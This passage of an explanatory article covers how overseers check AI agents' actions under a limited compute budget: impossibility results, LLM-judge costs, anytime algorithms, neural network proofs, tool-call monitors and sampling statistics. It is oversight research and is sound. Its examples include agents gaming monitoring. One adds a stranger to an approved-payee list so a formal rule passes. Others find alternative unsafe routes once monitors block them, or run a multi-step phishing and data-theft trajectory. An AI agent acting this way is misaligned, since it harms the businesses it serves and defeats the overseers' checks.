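# Anytime and partial verification of AI actions under a fixed compute budget

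## Why not every action of an AI agent can be fully checked

Anytime and partial verification means checking an AI agent's actions as far as a fixed compute budget allows, and stating how much confidence those checks support. It draws on formal verification (proving properties of programs), statistics and auditing. Overseers need it because agents take too many actions to analyse in full.

### Agents, actions and verifiers

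An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output becomes part of the conversation for the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The tool may be a web search, a terminal, an email account or a payment service.

An action is one step by which the agent affects something outside itself, such as a tool call, a command or a payment. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the task, the actions in order and the result of each. Trajectories can be long. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that two coding agents, RepairAgent and OpenHands, limit their runs to 40 and 100 rounds respectively.

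A verifier is any procedure that assesses an action or a trajectory. It can be a proof tool, a fixed rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. Its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of bad cases it passes.

An AI agent's mistaken payment takes effect as soon as it is sent, while an error in generated text does no damage until someone relies on it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the amount of checking an agent needs to the stakes of its actions, whether they can be undone, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. It gives payments, deletions and sent messages as examples of irreversible actions.

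Irreversible actions seem to be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. About 0.8% looked irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because they are a model's guesses from limited context. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which Anthropic explains by noting that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

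### Why full analysis fails

Checking an agent before it acts means covering everything it might do. If each step can return any of ten results, a run of 20 steps can unfold in 10²⁰ ways. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that a verifier which can only query the agent has no general way to avoid this problem. The paper models an agent that remembers its last L results, each a whole number from 0 to B. The verifier can present any memory to the agent and observe what it does next. The paper then constructs an agent that passes through every possible memory. A verifier that makes fewer than (B + 1)^L + L − 1 queries must skip at least one memory on that path, and the agent could make a dangerous request at that memory. The verifier would then get the same answers from a safe agent and a dangerous one. With ten possible results and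 a memory of 20, the verifier needs more than 10²⁰ queries.

Even when a verifier can read the agent's code or weights, the verification problem is still PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, tools reach their limits well before that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic coding tasks may involve hundreds.

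Many of an agent's actions are programs, such as scripts it writes and asks to run. Rice's theorem (1953) limits how fully these can be checked. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the argument for agents. For any program that may or may not halt, an agent could write the plan "run this program, then open the safe". The plan opens the safe exactly when the program halts. A verifier that sorted all such plans correctly would therefore determine whether every program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. Running the plan reveals a violation if one ever occurs, but a thousand steps without a violation don't show that the next step will be safe.

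Rice's theorem covers what a program does, but features of a program's text can be decidable, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out. A rule such as "no payment above $500" is easy to enforce when the payment is a plain tool call that states the amount. Checking becomes difficult again once the permitted tools include an interpreter, because the agent can then pass it a dangerous program as data.

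A time limit on plans makes it possible to check them fully, but doing so can still take a lot of computation. If plans may run for at most T steps, a verifier can run each one for T steps in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves that for any checker that is always right, there is some plan it can't check much faster than this. The proof uses a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives well before the limit is wrong.

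These are worst-case results, and ordinary programs are easier to check. Among 2.2 million random short programs, Pérez-Acle found 1.6% unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught all of them. The count excludes programs whose behaviour the simulation could not determine, which probably makes the test look more reliable than it is. Still, the difficulty comes mainly from plans that someone wrote to defeat the checker.

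When not every action can be fully checked, a system can reject any action it can't prove safe. A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is in fact safe under its stated assumptions. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel aims for soundness by accepting only the extension programs it can prove safe, which means it also rejects some harmless ones.

Even a perfect proof tool needs a precise statement of what to prove, and "harmful" is rarely defined that exactly. Franco and Gershenson decline to define danger because it is partly subjective: Alice may consider a program safe if it damages only Bob, and both may approve one that hurts Eve without their noticing. Translating plain-language rules into logic also introduces errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote valid planning code 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time.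 GPT-4o is long out of date and current models presumably do better, but a new domain still has no reference translation to check their output against.

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay only legitimate suppliers, and an engineer formalises this as "the payee must be on the approved list". An agent that adds a stranger to the list and then pays them satisfies the formula, so the proof tool correctly reports no violation even though the company has lost the money.

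### The cost of rereading the record

A language model acting as judge doesn't need a formula, because it can apply a rule written in plain English. However, it is not sound, and it has trouble with harm that builds up over many steps. Pramod and colleagues describe a trajectory of 72 messages, numbered from 0, in which the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, sends it at 32, collects passwords from the replies in the low 40s, and mails out stolen financial data at 68. A judge that checks one message at a time gets only part of this sequence. It could instead reread the whole record after every step, but that takes much more compute.

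Let a trajectory have n steps of ℓ tokens each (a token is the unit of text, roughly a short word, by which providers charge for language models). Reading every step once costs nℓ tokens. Rereading everything so far at each step costs

ℓ(1 + 2 + … + n) = ℓn(n + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length. For 20 steps the judge reads 210ℓ tokens instead of 20ℓ, about ten times as many. For 100 steps the factor is about fifty. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is milder in practice, because message lengths vary and a monitor need not judge every message. On the other hand, a judge that averages several samples per score pays for each of them.

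*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents through their internal activations, reports that GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, took about 1,160 tokens per episode to check the final answer alone and about 4,960 to check the full trajectory. Judge calls took one to three seconds on average. If the full trajectory were built up in 20 equal steps and the judge reread the whole record so far after each one, it would use roughly 50,000 tokens.

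The extra reading may not even help. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of how soon detectors catch misbehaving agents, a judge given the last five steps scored 0.59 for timely detection and took 510 milliseconds. Given the entire history, it scored 0.55 and took 850 milliseconds. A five-step window keeps total compute linear in the number of steps, but it would never contain both the phishing draft and the stolen data.

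### Four kinds of graded answer

Overseers cannot fully analyze every action, so they accept answers that are a matter of degree. Four kinds of statement are easy to confuse because each usually comes with a reassuring number. The example of an agent that pays invoices shows how most of them differ.

A proved bound on a quantity limits the total but not how often the agent fails. Suppose the agent's bank account has a hard limit of $5,000 a day, and someone has proved that no sequence of actions can get past it. The daily loss then cannot exceed $5,000, but every payment under the limit could still be fraudulent. A low failure rate also does not guarantee a limit on the total loss, because one bad payment from an account without a limit can be any size.

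A proof that covers only some cases is certain for those cases but gives no information about the others. Pérez-Acle describes a plan that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, no such number exists. In tests of up to a million steps, the plan passed every time. The longest test covered every even number up to 2,000,004, but nobody knows whether the plan would ever open the safe. A companion plan, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opens the safe at step 1,001. A proof that its first 1,000 steps are harmless would be correct and would cover 99.9% of the steps up to and including the violation, but the plan would still open the safe every time it ran.

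The error rate for a group of actions can differ greatly from the risk of a particular action in that group. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's payments are bad, measured over 1,000 payments. If 990 went to long-standing suppliers and none of those was bad, while 10 went to new accounts and one of those was, then the relevant rate for a payment to a new account is 10%. That is a hundred times the overall rate, though ten payments are far too few to estimate it precisely. Franco and Gershenson give an extreme example of an agent for which only one memory out of an astronomical number triggers the dangerous request, yet any long enough run is certain to reach that memory.

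A judge's score, unlike the rate, concerns one action, but it is usually not the probability that the action is bad. Monitors in the tests by Pramod and colleagues score suspicion from 1 to 10, and one experimental monitor gave the top score to about a quarter of the harmless trajectories. The meaning of a flag also depends on how common bad actions are. For example, a judge might catch every bad payment but also flag 10% of good ones. If 100 payments in 100,000 are bad, it flags those 100 and 9,990 good ones, so about 1% of its flags are right. If half the payments are bad, about 91% of its flags are right. Turning a score into a probability requires cases with known answers, drawn from the traffic in which the judge will work.

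### A running example

The methods for allocating a limited compute budget are easier to compare when applied to the same example. A hypothetical company's agents produce the following workload each day.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions | 100,000, in 5,000 trajectories of 20 |
| Budget for checking | 2,000 units |
| Thorough check | 1 unit per action; finds 90% of bad actions |
| Screen | 0.01 unit per action |
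| Irreversible actions | 1 in 100, so 1,000 a day; each costs $50,000 if bad |
| All other actions | 99,000 a day; each costs $200 if bad |

The budget is the fixed amount of computing, money or human time available for checking over the period. A unit can stand for any of these, if used consistently. The screen is a verifier that uses few enough units to run on every action, while the thorough check is more accurate but uses too many to run on them all. The figures are invented, though one irreversible action in a hundred is close to the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample.

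Thorough checks on every action would take 100,000 units, fifty times the budget, and would still miss one bad action in ten. The budget of 2,000 units covers thorough checks on 2% of the actions, or 100 complete trajectories out of 5,000. Choosing those actions at random would be wasteful, since one bad irreversible action does as much harm as 250 bad ordinary ones. The company could instead run the screen on every action for 1,000 units and have 1,000 left, exactly enough to check every irreversible action thoroughly. Whether that is a good use of the budget depends on how often the screen errs and how many of the 100,000 actions are bad, and the company knows neither at the start.

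## Verifiers that can be stopped early

An overseer does not always know how long a check can run. For example, a bank may close for the day or a customer may cancel an order while the verifier is still checking the payment. Only some verifiers have a usable partial answer when they are interrupted.

An anytime algorithm tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced these algorithms in 1988 for planning under time pressure, according to *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014).

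### Interruptible and contract algorithms

An interruptible algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. Hill climbing is an example, because it starts with a candidate solution and keeps replacing it with better ones. A contract algorithm also gives better answers when it has more time, but its running time has to be set before it starts, and it may return nothing if someone stops it early.

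A language-model judge told to reason for 2,000 tokens and then give a score is a contract algorithm, because if it is stopped after 1,500 tokens there is no score. A judge that gives many short, independent opinions and keeps a running average is interruptible. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) states that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones.

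A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computation, so it requires a measurable form of quality. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) lists certainty (how likely the answer is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how detailed it is). Asking a judge for more opinions can increase certainty. A tool that lowers its upper bound on a failure rate from 5% to 2% gains accuracy. A tool that first reports that a batch contains a bad payment, and later identifies which one, gains specificity.

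The theory usually assumes that running longer never makes the result worse. A verifier that computes guaranteed bounds can ensure this by keeping the tightest bounds it has found. The assumption is less safe for a language-model judge. In the StepShield tests, a judge that read the whole history did worse than one that read only the last five steps.

Most useful profiles also flatten out. A common model is

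Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ sets how quickly the algorithm works. If the first ten seconds bring the quality to 0.9, the next ten add only 0.09.

Zilberstein uses this model to divide a time t between two algorithms, where the output of one is the input of the other. A verifier might first translate a request into logic and then look for a proof. If the total quality is the sum of the two, the best split gives both stages the same marginal gain, so the first stage should get

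x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t)/(λ₁ + λ₂).

With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and four seconds in total, the translation gets 1.8 seconds and the proof gets 2.2. Adding the two qualities is a doubtful choice for verification, though, because a flawless proof of a mistranslated rule is useless. Multiplying them would probably fit better.

### Doubling the running time

Suppose the overseer has only a contract algorithm and does not know when she will have to stop. She can run it for one second, start again with two seconds, then four, then eight, and keep the answer from the longest run that has finished. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein suggested this schedule in 1991.

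The first n runs take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

seconds. The next run ends at 2^(n+1) − 1 seconds, and until then the best finished run is the one of length 2^(n−1). The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the time is gone and the answer isn't there yet. At that moment the ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run is almost

(2^(n+1) − 1)/2^(n−1) = 4 − 1/2^(n−1),

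which is always below four. For example, an interruption just before 31 seconds wastes the 16-second run and leaves the answer from the 8-second run. The overseer therefore always has an answer at least as good as a contract of a quarter of the elapsed time would have given. This factor is the acceleration ratio: how much faster the computer would have to be to make up for not knowing the deadline.

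Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a worst-case ratio of b²/(b − 1), which is lowest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and is 4.5 at both b = 1.5 and b = 3. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proves that no sequence of runs on one processor has a ratio below four, so less regular schedules can't do better either.

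The factor applies to time, and the loss in quality depends on the profile. With the exponential profile, a contract algorithm that would have reached a quality of 0.99 reaches only 0.68 in a quarter of the time. A proof attempt that yields nothing until it is complete may produce no result in that time.

Restarting a check also uses up budget. Suppose the invoicing company's thorough check is a contract algorithm, and the company runs it for 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1 unit so that it has a result if a payment deadline arrives early. A complete check then takes 1.875 units instead of 1. For 1,000 irreversible actions, that is 1,875 units, which leaves too little of the daily budget of 2,000 for the screen. If the company knows how long it can wait, it should run the algorithm only once.

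More processors reduce the delay but not the compute. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio on m processors is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m,

which is 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten. But ten processors at a ratio of 1.4 use 14 times the compute of the single contract they match, against four times for one processor.

The ratio gets much worse when several checks are waiting and the overseer does not know which answer she will need. For n problems on m processors, López-Ortiz and colleagues proved that the optimum is

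(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m).

With 20 pending actions and one processor, this is about 56. Most of that comes from not knowing which action will matter, since an overseer who knew the deadline but not the action would still have to split the time among all 20.

These are worst cases. An overseer who knows roughly when deadlines fall can choose running times to suit them, and some algorithms can reuse what an earlier run found. The clearest gain would come from using a verifier that is interruptible to begin with.

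### When to stop

Often nobody interrupts, and the overseer has to choose when further checking stops being worth its cost. Let V be the value of a perfect answer and c the cost of each second. With the exponential profile, the net value V(1 − e^(−λt)) − ct is highest at

t = ln(λV/c)/λ,

provided that λV is greater than c. Otherwise the check should not start. If a complete answer is worth $100, each second costs 50 cents and λ is 0.1, the overseer should stop after 30 seconds, with a quality of 0.95.

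This calculation fixes the stopping time in advance, which Zilberstein calls passive monitoring. It works well if the profile predicts each run closely. Active monitoring can do better when runs vary a lot or circumstances change during a run, because the controller checks the actual progress before deciding whether to stop.

Looking at a partial record also has a cost, especially if the record is long and a second model has to read it. For example, a proof attempt might, after ten seconds, be equally likely to be nearly finished or stuck. Ten more seconds would cost $10 and complete 90% of the nearly finished proofs and 10% of the stuck ones. Each finished proof saves a $30 manual review. Continuing without looking completes half the proofs, for an expected gain of $15 − $10 = $5. If the overseer looks first, she continues only with the nearly finished proofs, which gain $27 − $10 = $17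 each. These are half the cases, so the expected gain is $8.50 minus the cost of looking. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $3.50, but it is worth nothing if she would continue whatever she saw.

A simpler rule is to stop as soon as the expected benefit of running for another second no longer justifies the time. This works when returns diminish steadily, but it can end a proof attempt that would have shown little progress until it suddenly succeeded.

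### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, a method for proving properties of neural networks, is well suited to early stopping. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The aim is to prove that the network's output is safe for every input in some region, which testing cannot do because there are too many inputs to try.

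Suppose the designer has arranged the output so that zero or more means safe. The method keeps a list of regions and repeats these steps:

1. Take a region from the list and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the output over all of it.
2. If the lower bound is at least zero, the whole region is safe, so discard it.
3. If the upper bound is below zero, the whole region is unsafe, so report a violation.
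4. If zero lies between the bounds, split the region and put both parts back on the list.

The proof is complete if the list of regions empties. If time runs out first, the regions still on the list remain unverified.

A small network is enough to show this. It has one input x between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is 1 − 2x + x. Simple algebra turns this into 1 − x, which is never negative, so the network is always safe. But the cheapest bounding technique, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately and combines the worst cases, even when they can't occur together. For x between a and b it gives

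1 − 2b + a ≤ output ≤ 1 − 2a + b.

Over the full range the bounds are −1 and 2, which don't show whether it is safe. After a split at 1/2, the lower bound on the left half is 0, so that half is safe. Repeatedly splitting the unproved part on the right gives a proof for 1/2 to 3/4, then for 3/4 to 7/8, then for 7/8 to 15/16. After four splits in total, the method has proved 15/16 of the range safe, leaving only the inputs from 15/16 to 1.

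Every further split halves the remainder, but the list never empties, because the output at x = 1 is exactly zero. Borderline cases like this are a general problem for the method, and the usual remedy is to change the threshold slightly. If the designer accepts any output above −0.01, the proof finishes after seven splits.

A second network is the same except that it also subtracts 4 × ReLU(x − 15/16). This term is zero up to x = 15/16, so the first four splits give the same result as before, with 15/16 of the input range proved safe and 1/16 still open. But this network is unsafe for every input above 0.95.

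If inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the partial proof guarantees that either network's failure probability is at most 1/16 (6.25%). The true probabilities are 0 for the first network and 5% for the second. If all inputs fall between 0.96 and 1, the second network always fails. The proof is still correct, but its bound on the failure probability is now 1. In general, the bound is the probability that an input falls outside the proved part, so it depends on the input distribution. An attacker who can write the web pages that an agent reads can choose inputs outside the proved part.

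The proof can also be used to screen single inputs. An input of 0.4 lies in the proved part and can pass without further checking, while 0.97 needs another verifier. This screen never passes a bad case, but it raises some false alarms. If it applied to the company's 100,000 daily actions and they were uniformly spread, 1/16 of them would still need thorough checks. That is 6,250 checks a day, three times the budget. For the first network, two more splits would cut that to about 1,560.

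### Bounds on a failure probability

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this idea into an algorithm that reports probabilities at any time. The user supplies a distribution of inputs. The algorithm doesn't stop at the first violation, and keeps two totals: the probability of all regions it has proved unsafe, and the probability of all regions it has proved safe. Then

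proved unsafe ≤ failure probability ≤ 1 − proved safe.

The bounds start at 0 and 1. Once a region is decided, it stays decided, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. The gap between them is the probability of the undecided part.

For the second network above, with uniform inputs, the failure probability is between 0 and 1/16 after four splits. Splitting the remaining inputs at 31/32 gives an upper half where the output is at most −1/16, so every input there is unsafe. This narrows the failure probability to between 1/32 and 1/16, or 3.1% and 6.25%. The true value is 5%.

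The algorithm works on the most probable undecided regions first, because settling those closes the gap fastest. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are valid at every step and that they converge if two conditions hold: inputs almost never land exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the algorithm eventually gets to every undecided region and every input dimension. The splitting rule that worked best in their experiments doesn't meet the second condition. Mixing it with a rule that always splits the longest side meets the condition and performs about as well. Their implementation ignores rounding errors, so its guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem's.

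They tested the method on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. With uniform inputs, an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor produced these bounds on the rate of safety violations:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate, and time another tool took |
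|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

Each row is a measured performance profile with diminishing returns. For N4,3, the first ten seconds narrow the gap from 100 percentage points to 2.75, the next 50 seconds narrow it by 1.1 points, and the following 59 minutes by one more. How long to run the verifier depends on the decision. Ten seconds are enough to establish that all three rates are below 5%, but an overseer who needs to know whether N4,3's rate is below 2% has to wait longer than a minute.

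Sampling runs is sometimes faster than proving a limit. For N4,9, a sampling tool found an upper limit of 0.73% with 99.9% confidence in 20 seconds, while the proven upper limit was still 1.55% after a minute. For the other two networks, the proven limit after ten seconds was tighter than the sampled limit after about a minute. The proof method was both faster and tighter in 13 of 36 comparisons.

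The number of inputs limits the algorithm more than the number of neurons does. Boetius and colleagues built a set of fairness problems from US census data, with one to eight input variables. The algorithm solved each problem with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but could not solve the one with eight within an hour. Making the network larger, up to 10,000 neurons in one layer, hardly changed the running time. Boetius and colleagues warn, however, that the large networks may not have behaved in more complicated ways than the small ones. Eight variables is also far fewer than the thousands of tokens in an agent's prompt.

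### What current tools can prove

Most neural network verification tools give a yes-or-no answer, usually about whether a small change to an image could alter the network's classification. Many of them split on neurons instead of inputs. They treat a particular ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other, which removes the uncertainty about that neuron.

The method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reuses results from finished branches. For example, if a branch with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive is proved safe, no counterexample can have both inactive, and the tool can use that fact in the rest of the search. It then tries to prove safety with fewer neurons fixed, because a condition on fewer neurons rules out more cases.

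The method in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tightens the bounds before any splitting begins. Bounds that treat several neurons jointly are tighter but slow to compute, so the method computes them only for two or three neurons at a time, which it chooses by a rule of thumb.

| Source and test | Network size | Solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
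| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 images | 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters | 125 of at most 168 | 12.7 s |
| Zhou and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet images | 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters | 140 of at most 157 | 13.9 s |
| Shmuel and Katz, handwritten digits | 5 layers of 100 neurons | 100 of 100 | 67 s |
| Shmuel and Katz, handwritten digits | 8 layers of 100 neurons | 98 of 100 | 294 s |
| Shmuel and Katz, all tests | Small networks of several types | 301 of 344 | 619 s |

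The two sources used different hardware and tested different perturbations, so their times are not comparable. The mean times from Shmuel and Katz also leave out every query that hit the time limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours), so a tool that solves more hard cases can look slower.

In the same experiments, the choice of bounds affected how many of the 344 queries the tool solved within a fixed time limit. The unmodified tool solved 202. Adding joint bounds on a few neurons raised this to 301, but adding them on nearly all neurons lowered it to 94, because the tool spent too long computing bounds. The unmodified tool was also faster on many easy queries, which did not need the tighter bounds.

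For an overseer with a fixed compute budget, the main drawback is that a timeout can hide how much a run had settled. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues returns "unknown" at timeout if even one branch is open, whether the run had settled nearly everything or almost nothing. How hard it is to turn the open branches into a failure probability depends on how the verifier splits the problem. Splitting on inputs produces boxes, whose probability is easy to calculate, but splitting on neurons produces irregular shapes, and Boetius and colleagues note that calculating their probability takes a lot of computation. The techniques that scale to millions of parameters therefore don't yet give graded answers.

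Even 32 million parameters is small compared with the billions in a typical language model. Proving that slight changes to an image don't alter its label is also very different from proving that an agent won't email the wrong person.

### Proofs about language-model policies

If a task is small enough, we can prove properties of a language model's decisions without analysing its weights. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the model as a black box that chooses an action in each state. The user writes a formal description of the task's states, actions and the probability of each result. Starting from the initial state, the tool turns each state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. When no new states remain, a standard model checker calculates the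 exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

One of the tasks is to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice without falling into a hole, where two moves in three slip sideways. Four of the five small open language models would fall in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, was correctly proven to have zero probability of falling in. But its policy could reach only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven, so it could never finish the task.

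The completed analyses covered between 4 and 691 states, and querying the language model took most of the time. The largest analysis, of a simplified stock market, took 678 seconds and gave a bankruptcy probability of 0.15. The analysis of DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, took over four hours to cover 17 states in the ice environment. With the same model, the stock market analysis reached the five-hour limit and the tool reported no result.

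A verifier that has built only part of the set of states could still bound the probability of bankruptcy. Counting every unexplored state as a bankruptcy gives an upper bound, and counting every one as safe gives a lower bound. Exploring the most likely states first would narrow the gap between the two, much as in branch and bound.

These proofs require that the model's choice depend only on the current state and that the same prompt always produce the same answer, which Gross and colleagues arrange by fixing the random seed. Most agents read a growing conversation, so the state would have to include the whole history, and ten possible results per step again give 10²⁰ histories in 20 steps. A better language model would probably fall through the ice less often, but it wouldn't reduce the number of histories. The result also holds only for one wording of the prompt, one seed and one version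 of the model, and the analysis has to start again if any of them changes.

### Rules on tool calls

For agents in ordinary use, the most practical formal check is a rule on tool calls. A monitor intercepts each call and checks it against the rule before it runs. The rule can also cover the order of events, such as "no payment to an account until a person has approved that account". The monitor adds each approved account to a list and blocks payments to any account that isn't on it. Each check takes very little compute, and the monitor can apply an approval from step 2 at step 90 without rereading the record.

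If every payment has to pass through the monitor and the list is correct, no run of the agent can break the rule, regardless of how the underlying model works. This guarantee applies to whole trajectories, but it covers only what the rule expresses. Requiring human approval would stop the agent that put a stranger on the approved list and then paid them, but not an agent that pays an approved supplier ten times for the same invoice.

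A monitor can also run out of time partway through a long list of rules. The call has then passed the rules checked so far, but the rest are unchecked, so the overseer needs a default for whether to allow it. Blocking the call preserves the guarantee that every allowed call satisfies all the rules, but it causes false alarms. Blocking seems right for an irreversible payment but is probably too strict for a web search.

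Checking a whole plan before it starts would catch more, since the monitor could reject the first step of a harmful sequence. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check plans in advance, but most of their methods need a finite workflow specified beforehand. Checks during the run handle plans the agent makes up as it goes, though the guarantees in the studies cover only single steps or short horizons.

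Blocking bad steps also doesn't ensure that the task gets done safely. In one study of household agents in the review, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, on agents that handle customer transactions, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings those agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that the last finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

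## Estimating failure rates from sampled runs

When rules and proofs can't establish whether an agent is safe, an overseer can run it many times and count how often it fails. This gives an estimated failure rate with a stated confidence, but no guarantee about any single run.

Statistical model checking applies this idea systematically. The overseer states a property precisely, samples runs, tests each run against the property, and infers the probability of a violation. The number of runs she needs depends on the precision she wants, not on the number of possible histories, so she can use this method even though the 10²⁰ histories are too many to check exhaustively.

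### Stating the property

The property being checked must give a clear yes or no for every run. "The agent treats customer data responsibly" is too vague for that. A short program can check "no data access before login in the first 20 actions" by reading the trajectory and reporting a violation if a data request comes before the first successful login. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, call this a bounded property, because a run of finite length settles it. "The agent eventually logs out" is not bounded, since an agent that hasn't logged out after 20 actions might do so at the next one.

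A property can also concern how often something happens within a run. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2011) defines a logic for statements such as "the condition holds at more than 80% of time points". For the invoicing agent, this logic could express "the agent opened the invoice before at least 90% of its payments". Each run still passes or fails as a whole, so the resulting rate is a share of runs, not of payments.

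### How many runs an estimate takes

Let p be the true violation rate and p̂ the share of violations in k independent runs. Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the total chance of missing by ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this equal to the tolerated error probability δ gives

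k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an estimate within 0.01 of the true failure rate at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. Halving ε would quadruple the number of runs.

This is more than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. The interval excludes a failure rate only if a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the one observed would have had less than a 2.5% chance under that rate. For the same precision, it needs at most 9,701 runs, when about half the runs fail, and far fewer when failures are rare.

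Even so, the invoicing company's compute budget is too small for this. Thoroughly checking one trajectory takes 20 units, so checking 9,701 would use the entire checking budget for 97 days.

### When no run fails

Often the overseer only needs to know that the rate is below some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. She can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper bound after n clean runs is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

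p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n independent runs fails, n must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 runs, to get the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p below 1%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. At 99% confidence, it is roughly 4.61/n.

The company could check 299 trajectories in three days. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a failure, about a month's budget. Much smaller failure rates need other methods.

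Assessors of drug safety use the same shortcut for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. That matters for agents too. If only 10 of 300 clean runs included a payment to a new account, the bound for such runs is 26%, although the overall bound is 1%. (The shortcut would give 30%, as it is only accurate for n above about 30.)

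A zero-failure test can be too strict. An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs is well within a 1% limit, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, in which case the overseer would reject it.

She also can't simply extend the test after a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the same bound. Suppose she accepts the agent if none of the first 299 runs fail, but if exactly one fails, she continues to 473 and accepts the agent if there are no more failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass with probability 7.6% instead of the intended 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

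### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the overseer stop sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while limiting the chances of wrongly rejecting or wrongly accepting an agent. She chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and a higher, unacceptable rate p₁. She also chooses α, the chance of rejecting an agent whose rate is p₀, and β, the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₁. The range between p₀ and p₁ is called the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable to her.

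After m runs with f failures, she calculates how much more likely these results are under p₁ than under p₀. On a logarithmic scale this is

Λ = f ln(p₁/p₀) + (m − f) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

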